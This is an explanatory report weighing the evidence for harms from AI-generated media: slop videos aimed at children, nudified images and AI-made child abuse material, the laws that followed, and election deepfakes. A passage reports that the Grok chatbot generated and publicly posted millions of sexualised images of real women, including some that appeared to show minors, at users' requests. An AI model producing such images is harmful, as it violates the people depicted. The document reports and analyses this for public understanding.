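|---|---|
| GNET Insight, 10 August | The videos "may make violence seem funny, normal or even exciting to emulate" |
| Euronews, English headline, 17 August | Slop "could cause cognitive decline and violent tendencies among kids" |
| Euronews, German headline, 17 August | Slop weakens children's mental development and promotes a tendency to violence |
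| Euronews, Arabic headline, 17 August | Slop causes mental decline and violent tendencies in children |
| OECD incident entry | The videos are "causing realized harm rather than just a potential risk" |

Pugnana and colleagues wrote about "brain rot", internet slang that they defined as the psychological and cultural effects of constantly consuming fast, overstimulating media. They also said that watching the videos took no cognitive effort. Neither remark is a finding about memory or attention, and the phrase "cognitive decline" does not appear in the Insight. Euronews also wrote of "kids" and "children's feeds", where the Insight had "minors and youth".

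Software wrote the OECD entry, which carries a notice that it does not represent the organisation's official views. The software seems to have recorded a warning that videos might radicalise young people as a report that they had done so, without any new evidence. It did much the same with Chinese news reports from November 2025, when the *People's Daily* warned that disturbing AI videos were "poisoning" children. The resulting entry, *AI-Generated Disturbing Videos Harm Children's Mental Health in China*, describes "an ongoing situation with realized harm potential", which could mean either potential or actual harm. Anyone who counts the database's incidents as cases of harm will include both entries.

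The Next Web's *An analysis links violent AI ‘slop’ to ‘brain rot’ and violence* pointed out in the same month that the Insight was not an experiment and had no sample of children, no cognitive tests and no control group. But the article was too generous in saying that Pugnana and colleagues wrote "in the conditional throughout", because they also stated flatly that violent slop reinforces "a fascination with violence for violence's sake" and normalises extremist imagery. Euronews exaggerated a commentary that was already more confident than its evidence allowed, since Pugnana and colleagues could have collected the same posts and comments even if the videos had never affected anyone.

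### Do young children see frightening videos?

Reports about AI slop usually mix three claims that need different evidence: that it frightens young children, that it impairs their learning, and that it makes viewers violent or extreme.

A few verified cases, together with the earlier work on Elsagate, leave little doubt that small children come across disturbing AI videos, but they don't show how often. Allison Sims, a mother in Texas, found disturbing Shorts in her two-year-old's watch history and shared some of the videos, including AI-generated ones, with the *Times*. The *Times* also found AI clips on YouTube Kids.

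There is less evidence about the worst material. *Facebook Is Hosting Huge Numbers of Horrifying AI-Generated Videos* (Christian, 2026) describes accounts that post AI videos of small children being beaten, burned and locked in cages. The accounts show that Facebook was willing to host these videos, but not that children watched them.

Nobody seems to have surveyed how many children AI videos have frightened, or how badly, though asking parents about nightmares and refusals to sleep could answer much of this. Frightening a toddler is reason enough to restrict a video, as it is with horror films, whether or not the video leads to crime.

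### Do confusing videos impair learning?

In its letter, Fairplay states as fact that slop "harms children's development" by distorting their sense of reality, overloading their minds and taking up time they need for play and sleep. It later concedes that "there is much we don't know" about the effects of AI content on children. Much of its case relies on reasoning from child psychology. Radesky told the *Times* that, at worst, a video could be so fantastical that it overloads the child. The psychologist Rachel Barr gave the example of AI clips in which giraffes dive into swimming pools. A small child has to work out how a real-looking animal and a real-looking pool fit together, and learns nothing about giraffes or swimming. Barr also acknowledged that few studies have examined how short videos affect young children.

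Older experiments give this reasoning some support. Very young children usually learn less from a video than from someone showing them the same thing in person. In 2011 the psychologists Angeline Lillard and Jennifer Peterson randomly assigned 60 four-year-olds to nine minutes of a fast, fantastical cartoon, a slower educational programme, or drawing. The children who had watched the fast cartoon then did worse on tests of self-control and memory. In later experiments, Lillard's team found that impossible events seemed to matter more than speed, and slop is full of impossible events. But the children took the tests within minutes of watching, so the results do not show whether watching such videos every day has a lasting effect.

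A few recent studies have used AI-made material, but none tests slop on the children it is said to harm. *A novel approach to exploring infant gaze patterns with AI-manipulated videos* compared where infants aged 12 to 14 months looked in original videos and in AI-altered copies. Its researchers call it the first study of its kind. They matched the two versions closely to keep them natural, so the altered videos were very different from slop such as a horse hatching out of an egg. The study also did not measure learning.

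*Children's susceptibility to content generated by artificial intelligence* comes closer to the worry about whether children can tell what is real. Children watched an adult ask a "SmartBot" for a story about space and a picture of a golden retriever, then guessed whether other texts and pictures came from the SmartBot or from a woman called Ms. Shelby. This tests whether children can tell who made a text or picture. A child who can't may still know whether what a picture shows could really happen.

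*Learning Gain and User Experience of AI Avatar–Based and Human-Presented Explainer Videos* measured learning in a randomised trial with 13 participants. People learned a good deal from both AI-presented and human-presented videos, and the researchers detected no difference between the two. The trial was far too small to rule out a difference, and it did not involve young children. It does suggest that people can still learn from a coherent lesson when an AI presents it. When Jones (2025) looked at slop among biomedical teaching videos, the specific hazards to learning were still unknown.

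*AI Videos Are Warping Early Learning, Teachers Say* (Stone, 2026) describes problems that teachers have begun to report in class. These reports are worth following up, but they are a case series, and a teacher who has heard of "baby slop" will naturally think of it when a five-year-old can't sit still.

Medical bodies are already advising parents without waiting for better studies. The Canadian Paediatric Society (2026) tells parents that AI content for babies, toddlers and preschoolers has "no benefit" and can only confuse and overwhelm them. This is sensible advice, because a toddler who misses these videos loses very little, but as a factual claim it goes well beyond what the studies show.

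Whether slop makes children worse off depends partly on what it replaces. Syeda Jaria Hassan, who makes AI cartoons for children in Pakistan, told the *Times* that children's television has relied on bright visual effects for years. Fairplay's letter says that only about 5% of YouTube videos labelled educational are of high quality, an estimate that dates from 2020, before today's video generators. The added harm may be small if slop mostly replaces other bad videos, but it could be considerable if slop replaces sleep, play or a programme like *Daniel Tiger's Neighborhood*, which child development experts help to write.

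Fairplay ends by pointing to "the absence of evidence that AI slop is safe", but such evidence is equally absent for any new children's programme. A better reason to treat AI videos differently is scale, since one person can make several a day and a platform can play them to millions of toddlers before anyone has watched them through. That supports checking videos before they reach YouTube Kids, but gives much less support to the demand to ban every AI-made children's video, including the good ones.

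YouTube could also settle much of the question itself by giving Fairplay's proposed parental switch to a randomly chosen half of families first. Researchers could then compare the two groups' sleep, tantrums and vocabulary a year later. YouTube has to decide whether to give families the switch, and this experiment would test the effect of doing so.

### Do gory cartoons make children violent?

No study appears to have tested whether violent AI videos make children aggressive. The nearest evidence, the research on violent video games, gives little reason to expect much effect. But most of those studies followed older children and teenagers, so they cannot rule out an effect on three-year-olds.

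The claim about radicalisation is harder to test and has less evidence behind it. The comments that Pugnana and colleagues quoted came from people who already knew the slogans. Some may have been extremists and others teenagers mocking extremists, and a line like "POTATO SUPREMACY" does not show which. Even if every commenter were a committed neo-Nazi, that would not show that the videos had converted anyone. To establish that, researchers would have to follow similar accounts over time and see whether those that were shown the vegetable videos were more likely to move on to real propaganda.

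Pugnana and colleagues made one narrower claim that investigators could check without a theory of how watching affects the mind. They said that comment sections often work as "communication hubs", where users explain where the copied material comes from. If so, a curious 13-year-old could follow a commenter's directions from a cartoon to an actual Islamic State video, and a researcher could follow the same directions and count how often they lead there. The best-documented harm in the American comics inquiry, the sale of children's addresses, could also be checked without a theory of how media affects the mind. Pugnana and colleagues gave no count of comments that explain the source, and did not follow any user from a vegetable video to an extremist channel.

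## AI-made sexual images of real people and of children

A faked nude photograph of a schoolgirl harms her even if the classmates who share it never behave differently afterwards. The cartoon vegetables on TikTok could do harm only by changing the people who watched them. Comics, horror films and shooting games mostly showed drawings or paid actors, so campaigners had to argue that the audience went on to hurt somebody. The research that cast doubt on that argument doesn't address whether a picture harms the person in it.

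Nudification is the use of AI to turn a photograph of a clothed person into a sexual image. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) means images or video that sexually depict children, whether photographed or AI-made, so a nudified photograph of a child can be CSAM. Some AI-made CSAM shows a child who does not exist. The case against that material depends much more on what viewers do than the case against images of real children does. Similarly, a faked clip of a politician matters mainly if it misleads voters.

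### What happens to the people depicted

Reporters for Tech Policy Press describe a British sex worker, whom they call Laura, who came across a faked picture of herself kissing a celebrity. She felt sick and saw it as a betrayal. She was used to posting sexual photographs of herself, so prudishness can hardly explain her reaction, but she had not agreed to this picture.

The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline, the main American channel for reporting child sexual exploitation. Its report *Generative AI (GAI)* lists more than 275 identified direct victims of AI-made child sexual abuse material in 2024 and 2025. In many cases the offender was someone in the child's life. Strangers also use faked images for blackmail, sometimes after a child has refused to send a real one. In South Korea, people made fake nudes of girls and young women from more than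 500 schools and universities in 2024 and shared them in large Telegram groups, according to a *Spiegel* report quoted by AlgorithmWatch.

Case series like these are enough to show harm when the image itself is the harm. A comparison group would still help to show how long the distress lasts, how often it leads to depression or leaving school, and whether a fake hurts less than a leaked photograph. An expert interviewed by the EESC, an EU advisory body, noted the common observation that fake images are no less traumatic than real ones, which is plausible but is not a measurement. According to RC Trust's *Artificial does not mean harmless*, the social psychologist Jessica Szczuka thinks researchers still need to study carefully how discovering such an image affects a child.

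Thorn, an American child-safety organisation, surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 in late 2024 for *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025). One in eight said they knew someone whom others had targeted with a fake nude, and one in 17 said it had happened to them. Only about 70 people gave that second answer, and as with the British survey of "video nasties", a few false answers can noticeably inflate such a small share. Even if the true share were a third as large, it would still mean one teenager in every two classrooms or so.

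Report Remove helps British children get sexual images of themselves taken down. In the first half of 2026 it received 420 reports in which the child believed the image was fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Not all of those images were AI-made, and part of the rise may come from more children knowing about the service. In the United States, NCMEC's Take It Down offers similar help for images of under-18s, and adults can use StopNCII.org.

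### Grok and the three million images

The largest known burst of such images came from Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. Grok gained a picture-editing feature in late December 2025. Users soon began replying to women's photos of themselves by asking Grok to undress the women, and Grok posted the results publicly. X restricted the feature on 14 January, although Grok's separate app reportedly still undressed real people, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to block the chatbot.

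The New York Times concluded in *Musk’s AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days* that at least 41% of Grok's posts over nine days, or 1.8 million, probably contained sexualised images of women. Its reporters used AI models to sort 525,000 of Grok's images from the first week of January and checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok produced over 11 days. It classed 65% of the sample as sexualised, which suggests a total of about 3 million.

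The CCDH also found 101 sexualised images that seemed to show children, or 0.5% of its sample, which suggests about 23,000 such images in all. Because the sample contained so few cases, chance alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. The count also depends on AI software, which helped to judge who looked like a child.

These totals depend on what counts as "sexualised". The CCDH included images of people in underwear or swimwear, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*. Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* notes that the CCDH did not assess whether anyone had consented. Some of the people shown may have requested the images themselves, and others may not be real. Yet OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), another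 database entry written by software, reports the estimate as "around 3 million non-consensual sexualized images".

Other samples suggest that the shorter claim is exaggerated but not absurd. *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), by the European research group AI Forensics, found that 53% of some 20,000 Grok images contained people in minimal clothing, 81% of whom appeared to be women. The Guardian reported that a doctoral researcher in Dublin had examined about 500 posts and found that nearly three quarters were requests for nonconsensual images of real women or minors with clothing removed or added. Nobody has shown that those posts were typical. But even if only one in ten of the 3 million images showed a real person who had not agreed, Grok would have made 300,000 of them in 11 days. The number of women affected is unknown, since users could request images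 of the same woman more than once.

### Three growth rates from one charity

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and gets it removed, has counted AI-made material for several years. In 2025 it recorded 491 reports containing realistic AI-made images, up 154% from 193 the year before, according to the IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*. Those reports held 8,029 criminal images and videos, an increase of only 14%, Desmarais (2026) reported for Euronews. The number of AI-made videos rose from 13 to 3,440, according to The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026), and analysts put almost two thirds of them in the most extreme category under British law.

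So a writer could truthfully report a rise of 14%, 154% or more than 26,000%. The last figure reflects a very small starting number and a year in which AI video became convincing. None of these figures shows how many children were depicted. The Internet Watch Foundation warns in *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* that its figures do not necessarily represent unique individuals, because some creators make large sets of images of the same child.

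The AI reports made up about one in 640 of the 312,030 reports of abuse imagery that the charity confirmed in 2025. But its analysts recognise AI images partly by obvious mistakes in them, as Euronews' *‘Infinite violations’* (2026) explains. As the tools improve, more fakes will pass for photographs and analysts will miss them, so the AI count may be too low by an unknown amount.

### The reports that contained no AI images

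The most widely quoted number was far more misleading. In July 2025 the *New York Times* reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 reports of AI-related CSAM in six months, against 67,000 in all of 2024. The headline was "A.I.-Generated Images of Child Sexual Abuse Are Flooding the Internet". About 380,000 of the reports came from Amazon, and for half a year nobody outside the company seemed to know why it had filed so many.

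Bloomberg found the reason in January 2026. Amazon had been checking material it meant to use to train its AI models against a database of known abuse images of real children. It reported every match through a form with a single checkbox marked "Generative AI", although none of its reports concerned AI-made material. The company had also deliberately set its scan to flag too much, which it said "yields a high percentage of false positives", according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026). Many of the reports may therefore have involved no abuse images at all.

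Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher, calculated in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* (2026) that at least 78% of the "Generative AI" reports in those six months involved no AI-made CSAM. She and her colleagues had already learned from interviews that companies ticked the box for different things, including known images in training data, new AI-made pictures and written requests for such pictures. By then a press release for a Senate bill had cited the newspaper's article as evidence that AI-made material was spreading rapidly. The *Times* had corrected its story a day after publication to say that the total included attempts to make such material. Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* points out that the correction still missed what had happened.

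NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that Amazon's reports did not include the file or any detail about where it came from. Amazon said it had told NCMEC in 2024 that it would not have enough information to make the reports useful, according to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*.

In March 2026 NCMEC published a full breakdown for 2025 in NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026). The total had reached 1.5 million.

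| What the reports concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon's matches in training data, with no actionable information | 1.1 million |
| CSAM that other companies found in training data | over 12,000 |
| Users making or possessing AI-made CSAM | over 7,000 |
| Users attempting to make it | over 30,000 |
| Users applying AI tools to existing CSAM | over 145,000 |
| Other exploitation, such as abusive chats | over 3,000 |
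| Some link to AI, but too little detail to say what | over 133,000 |

About three quarters of the 1.5 million reports came from scans of training data, and fewer than one in 200 were clearly about users who had made or held AI-generated CSAM. Anyone who quoted the total as a count of AI images gave a figure that was far too high.

But the correction also went too far. Pfefferkorn concluded that there had never been a massive increase, partly because an NCMEC official had told Bloomberg that AI-related reports from everyone except Amazon came in "really, really small volumes". The March breakdown lists at least 330,000 such reports, which is a small share of the 21.3 million reports of every kind that NCMEC received in 2025 but about five times the AI-related total for 2024 with Amazon included. The largest identified group concerned people altering existing abuse images, most of which presumably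 show real children. Some of the growth may come from companies looking harder or ticking the box more often. The companies' labels, which exaggerated the problem elsewhere, also missed most of the AI-made material that NCMEC's own staff found. Between 2023 and 2025, staff labelled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-made, while the companies that sent them in had labelled just over 11,000.

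Amazon's matches are disturbing for a different reason. The correct ones are photographs of real children being abused, and they had spread widely enough to turn up in a company's training data.

### Do synthetic images lead viewers to offend?

Wholly synthetic CSAM, which depicts no real child, is a narrower category than it sounds. The IWF finds that people often make AI images using pictures of real victims, and researchers have found CSAM in datasets used to train some AI models. People disagree about how the remaining images affect viewers. Some fear that they make abuse seem normal and draw viewers towards real children. Others suggest that they could replace worse behaviour by giving people attracted to children an outlet that needs no victim.

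There is almost no direct evidence for either. *Artificial intelligence and child sexual abuse*, a review from the Australian Institute of Criminology, covered research from January 2010 to March 2024 and found 33 empirical studies on both subjects. All 33 were about using AI to detect or investigate abuse, and none examined how offenders use AI.

People who expect escalation have to reason from older evidence. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025), by Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, cites research suggesting that people who view CSAM tend to hold beliefs that minimise the harm, which lets them justify carrying on. This makes the fear plausible, since it is easier to believe that nobody was hurt when the child is not real. But the research describes people who already offend, and cannot show whether the images gave them those beliefs. The Global Initiative, which studies organised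 crime, says the evidence suggests that synthetic images will not replace real exploitation, but the support it offers is a claim about possible harm, the images' "potential to attract new offenders".

The idea that sexual images of children can substitute for abuse rests on one natural experiment. After Communism fell in 1989, pornography became widely available in Czechoslovakia, and for years possessing CSAM was not a crime in what is now the Czech Republic. Milton Diamond and colleagues reported in 2011 that recorded child sexual abuse fell. But policing and almost everything else in the country changed in the same years, and most abuse is never reported to the police. Ó Ciardha and colleagues also doubt that such data can settle the matter. Even if the finding were sound, it would not justify the material in circulation then, because children suffered when it was made.

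Follow-up studies of convicted men suggest that recorded sexual offences against a person, an outcome researchers could measure, would be rare. In *Contact Sexual Offending by Men With Online Sexual Offenses* (2011), Michael Seto, Karl Hanson and Kelly Babchishin pooled nine such studies, in which most of the men had been caught with CSAM. Over periods of a year and a half to six years, the authorities recorded a new sexual offence against a person by about 2% of the men. The true share is certainly higher, because many victims never tell anyone. The studies also can't show whether the images caused any of these offences, because there was no comparison group of similar men who had not seen them.

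Better evidence will be hard to get because researchers can't ethically assign people to view such images, viewers hide what they do, and in many countries admitting it would mean confessing to a crime. Szczuka thinks the evidence is too weak to show whether the material prevents offences or makes them more likely. That is the fairest reading, so neither those who want to ban wholly synthetic images nor those who want to permit them can rely on findings about viewers.

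Another argument against realistic images of this kind does not depend on viewers' later behaviour. Analysts increasingly struggle to tell synthetic pictures from photographs, so police may spend time looking for a child who does not exist and take longer to reach a real one.

American law already distinguishes harm to the person depicted from harm that viewers might go on to cause. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on "virtual" child pornography in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*. The government had argued that such images could lead to abuse, but the majority called that link "contingent and indirect". The Court left in place a ban on altered pictures of identifiable children, noting that those pictures affect the interests of real children. Prosecutors can still bring obscenity charges over some wholly synthetic images.

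### Bans, removal duties and free speech

The Take It Down Act, which became US federal law in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such an image, and copies of it, within 48 hours of a request from the person shown. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces this rule, and its *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explains how to complain. When the rule took effect, the FTC sent warning letters to a dozen websites, Newsroom America reported. In June the Justice Department seized websites that had published fake nudes of famous women, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026).

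Civil-liberties groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, supported the Act's aim but objected to its removal rule. A platform risks a penalty if it ignores a valid request but is protected if it deletes a lawful picture in good faith, so its safest course is to delete whatever anyone complains about. Supporters can reply that the rule covers only intimate images, and that complainants must sign the request and state a good-faith belief that there was no consent. These conditions limit abuse, but the Act provides no specific penalty for a false request. Counting the false requests would settle much of this argument.

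Minnesota lawmakers voted 197 to 1 for a law aimed at the tools used to make sexual images of real people. The law, which took effect on 1 August 2026, bars website operators, software developers and others from letting users create realistic images that show an intimate body part of an identifiable person when the original picture did not. Companies face penalties of up to $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on 27 July, calling the law an overbroad restriction on speech. According to TechSpot, xAI said the ban might cover shirtless men and harmless pictures in swimwear, and that a business whose users made 100,000 prohibited images could owe $50 billion.

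On 4 September Judge Donovan Frank let the state enforce the law while the case continued. He called the constitutional questions complex but wrote of the "undisputed harm" from the technology (MPR News, *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection*, 2026). xAI had not disputed the state's interest in curbing the images, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). By contrast, California lost its video-game case in 2011 largely because it could not prove that the games did harm.

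The argument over Minnesota's ban on AI nudification is about how much lawful speech it would catch. Masnick (2026), who writes for the technology site Techdirt, thinks nudification apps deserve to be shunned but calls the law "ridiculously overbroad". On 2 October a federal appeals court put the law on hold while xAI appeals, according to Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring ‘nudified’ photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), so it gives little indication of how the judges will rule.

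The European Union's ban is more detailed, and its text answers some of the same objections. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amends the AI Act to forbid companies from selling or offering AI systems meant to make CSAM or intimate images of people without their consent. The ban also covers general-purpose systems if such images are a foreseeable result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. Organisations and professionals also break the law if they use a system to make such images. The AI Act does not apply to people who use AI for purely personal purposes, though they may still face criminal charges under national law. Adults can consent to images of themselves, and the rule on intimate images leaves out cartoons, medical uses and people who can't be identified. The ban on CSAM includes wholly synthetic images, for which the lawmakers cite a risk of "normalising" violence against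 children. That claim about viewers is unproven, whereas the lawmakers' reasons for the rule on intimate images are mostly about the person depicted.

The lawmakers call the ban's restriction on free expression closely tailored. Its rule on images of adults applies only when an image exposes intimate parts or shows explicit sexual activity. Many of the pictures that Grok made in January showed women in bikinis or underwear, so the ban, which the European Parliament and governments adopted six months later, would probably not cover them. Other European law may still apply.

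The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Research for Green members of the European Parliament found that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still online in the EU that afternoon (NewsIreland.EU, *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online*, 2026). The sites had drawn more than 38 million visits in October, over 6 million of them from the EU. A year earlier, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, had counted just over 10 million visits to ten such sites. The two groups chose their sites separately, so the figures do not show that traffic nearly quadrupled. Visit counts also do not measure how many images were made or how many people were victimised.

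The Next Web points out that closing the sites would not remove the underlying models, which anyone can host elsewhere. The European Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they are stopping the spread of the tools. Only one of the ten sites appeared to have gone offline, and it was governed by Estonian law.

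## Deepfakes and elections

Before the 2024 elections, politicians, journalists and researchers warned that deepfakes would mislead voters on a huge scale. A deepfake is audio, an image or a video, made or altered with AI, that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. Nearly half the world's population had the chance to vote in 2023 and 2024, so those elections have partly tested the warning. Unlike faked sexual images, political deepfakes do most of their damage, if they do any, by changing what people believe or how they vote.

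### The forecasts

Nancy Gibbs, who directed a media and politics centre at Harvard, said history would look back on 2024 as "the first AI election", according to Harvard Magazine's *AI and Democracy* (2023). In January 2024 the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the most severe short-term global risk and said AI was amplifying them. Calvet-Bademunt, who writes for a free-speech think tank, quotes Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, calling deepfakes of politicians "an atomic bomb" that could change voters' preferences.

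Experts were also worried. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) cites a large survey in which 86% of AI researchers were significantly or extremely concerned about AI and the spread of false information. It also quotes one forecast of a "tech-enabled Armageddon". Such forecasts are hard to judge exactly right or wrong because they predicted general upheaval rather than a specific effect on votes.

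### What reviewers found in 2024

*We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, an essay by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute, examines every case in *Wired* magazine's database of AI use in 2024 elections around the world. Kapoor and Narayanan found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. A Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis used an AI copy of it to talk to voters, and Venezuelan journalists used AI presenters to avoid government reprisals. The essay first said that most of the uses were not deceptive, and a correction changed this to half. Four of the other 39 cases were financial scams, which leaves 35 attempts at political deception.

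Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that each deceptive item would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI. Indian editors made the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi appear to predict his own defeat by cutting the word "not" from a speech. In a count of known falsehoods about the American election, "cheap fakes", made with ordinary editing or mislabelled footage, were seven times as common as AI-made ones.

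The best-known deepfake of the year was a phone call in which a copy of President Biden's voice told up to 20,000 New Hampshire voters not to vote in the primary. A magician from New Orleans made the recording in 20 minutes for $1, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*. An impersonator might have charged several hundred times as much, but either way somebody had to place the calls, and the consultant who commissioned them faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges. Kapoor and Narayanan say the calls' effect is unclear. American records show who voted, so anyone with the list of numbers could estimate the effect by comparing turnout among the people called with turnout among similar voters.

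PolitiFact found that nobody repeated the trick. Bruce Schneier of Harvard told PolitiFact that AI did not drive the two big falsehoods of the campaign's last weeks, about immigrants eating pets and about disaster relief. Another researcher thought deepfakes had been quite effective at stirring up hostility between the parties. Calvet-Bademunt reports that the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national AI institute, found no significant evidence that AI had altered election results in countries including the UK and France.

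These reviews have limits. Kapoor and Narayanan had already predicted that AI would not cause a wave of misinformation, and Simon had argued in 2023 that such fears were overblown, so they were partly judging their own predictions. The databases include only the fakes that somebody noticed. Neither review compared the votes of people who saw a fake with those of people who didn't, so deepfakes may have changed some votes without anyone knowing. But fact-checkers in dozens of countries would probably have noticed a wave of fakes big enough to destabilise societies.

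### Demand and supply

Simon and Altay explain the quiet year by breaking a common fear into three steps, all of which must happen for it to come true: AI produces more false material than reliable material, the false material reaches people, and it persuades them. They grant the first step for the sake of argument but think most fakes fail at the second, because people's attention is limited.

Suppose a committed partisan has time for ten political posts a day and enjoys reading that the other side is corrupt. If the internet already holds a thousand false posts saying so, adding a million more won't increase the number this person reads. On this view, demand, not supply, limits misinformation. Extra fakes would matter only if partisans previously had too few to read, or if the new ones won over people who weren't looking for them. Simon and Altay cite research that finds exposure to false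 and inflammatory content to be low on average and concentrated in a small group who seek it out.

They doubt that realism helps much either, because people judge a clip partly by who shares it. A grainy phone video from the BBC will persuade more people than a polished one from a stranger. As for the third step, one American campaign showed 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with minimal effect. This large experiment is strong evidence that mass persuasion is hard, but weaker evidence about deepfakes, since viewers know that an advertisement is meant to persuade them.

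*Generative Propaganda* (2025) offers a different explanation for how people use political deepfakes. Influencers and political consultants often make their use of AI obvious, or use it to promote their own side, because a hidden smear could get them into legal trouble or damage their reputation. If weak demand held deepfakes back, better tools should change little, but if fear of these consequences did, anonymous accounts and foreign governments have less reason for restraint.

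Kapoor and Narayanan think their argument applies best to close, polarised races in which the parties can already reach everyone. It also seems to fit opinions better than plain facts. Simon and Altay note that when Queen Elizabeth II died, people believed the news at once because they trusted the journalists who reported it. Hardly anyone had been seeking out that news to confirm their worldview. People might believe a false report just as quickly if a forger could pass for a trusted broadcaster.

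### The fake withdrawal of Catherine Connolly

Three days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a video appeared online in the style of a bulletin from RTÉ, the national broadcaster. An AI copy of the newsreader Sharon Ní Bheoláin announced that Catherine Connolly, the leading candidate, had withdrawn. An AI copy of Connolly then confirmed it "with great regret".

The video stayed on Facebook for almost 12 hours and was shared nearly 200 times, according to The Irish Times' *Meta removes AI video purporting to show Catherine Connolly quitting presidential race* (2025). The account that posted it was called "RTÉ News AI", which might have warned a careful viewer. Pinsent Masons' *Irish presidential deepfake row raises need for better persona protection rights* reports more than 30,000 views, and the Irish Examiner's *'Malicious deepfake'* reports tens of thousands on both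 Facebook and X. Even if every view came from a different voter, 30,000 views would amount to about 1% of Ireland's more than three million registered voters.

Connolly won the presidency, according to International IDEA, which monitors elections. The video therefore did not cost her the presidency, but it may still have cost her votes. If a few thousand votes had decided the race, people would have argued about whether the same video, with the same number of views, had changed the result, and nobody could have settled the question.

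The OECD's database of AI incidents, whose software had already recorded warnings about cartoon vegetables as actual harm, similarly treated this video's reach as harm. The entry, OECD's *AI Deepfake Video Disrupts Irish Presidential Election* (2025), says the video was "widely viewed and shared, indicating realized harm". Views and shares measure exposure, not whether anyone believed the video or stayed home on election day because of it.

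Connolly had a legitimate complaint however voters responded, because somebody had faked her saying things she had not said. The case also exposes a gap in the demand argument, because the forger did not need an audience that wanted the story to be true. Removing one copy of a deepfake may not be enough. Art O'Leary, the head of Ireland's Electoral Commission, told a parliamentary committee that tackling deepfakes was like "whack-a-mole" (RTÉ's *Tackling AI deepfakes like 'whack-a-mole'*).

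### What British voters said in 2026

Britain held local and devolved elections on 7 May 2026. In a poll by the think tank Demos, 42% of people said they were worried about the effect of fake videos on those elections and 23% said they were not (Cooke, 2026, in The Independent). A Demos director said millions of people reported encountering AI-made political content.

Such reports depend on people recognising AI-generated content when they see it. In a YouGov poll that March for the fact-checking charity Full Fact, only 3% of adults said they found it very easy to tell whether a video was real or AI-generated (Full Fact, 2026). Some respondents in the Demos poll will have missed convincing fakes, and others will have mistaken real footage for AI.

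In the Full Fact poll, 80% of adults were concerned about political misinformation, and 27% of those, or about 22% of all adults, said it had affected their likelihood of voting over the past year. If even a small share of them stayed home as a result, the harm would be considerable. But the question covered all political misinformation, not only AI-generated content, and people are poor judges of why they did or didn't vote. Warnings about deepfakes may also reduce trust. People who expect fakes are easier to convince that a genuine recording is fake, which lets politicians dismiss embarrassing evidence.

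Full Fact suspected AI involvement in four of its published fact checks in November 2024 and in at least 27 in October 2025. A year later, AI-made falsehoods were nearly a quarter of everything it checked, according to Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026). Its staff choose what to check, so these numbers do not measure how common the fakes are, but such a large increase probably reflects a real rise in their number. But Full Fact says the misleading use of genuine information is more common than fabrication. Before the May elections, it looked at more than 50 party leaflets containing charts or graphics and found that at least 14 had no reliable evidence for a claim about how local people would vote, or misled readers in some other way.

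### 112 items and their potential for harm

In a separate study with the University of Westminster, Full Fact examined 112 pieces of AI-made or AI-altered false information that people in the UK had seen tens of millions of times between January 2025 and March 2026. They included videos, audio, images and false statements from chatbots, on subjects including scams, health, crime and politics. Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK* judges that 46 (41%) had a substantive potential to cause, or to have caused, specific harm, and that the other 66 (59%) had little or no such potential.

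The ratings come from a model by Peter Cunliffe-Jones, a former journalist who founded the fact-checking organisation Africa Check. CAMRI's *Trial finds predictive model helps fact-checkers identify false claims*, from the University of Westminster's media research institute, sets out its three questions:

1. Would someone who believed the claim have a substantively false understanding of the facts?
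2. Do enough people believe it to bring about the harm in question?
3. Do those people have the means and the motive to act on it, now or later?

The second threshold depends on the harm. One believer is enough for a vigilante attack or a dangerous home remedy, but changing the result of an election may take thousands. This is a sensible way to decide what to check first, and it avoids treating every falsehood as dangerous. Of the 112 items, 94 were substantively false, and about half of those were rated low for harm.

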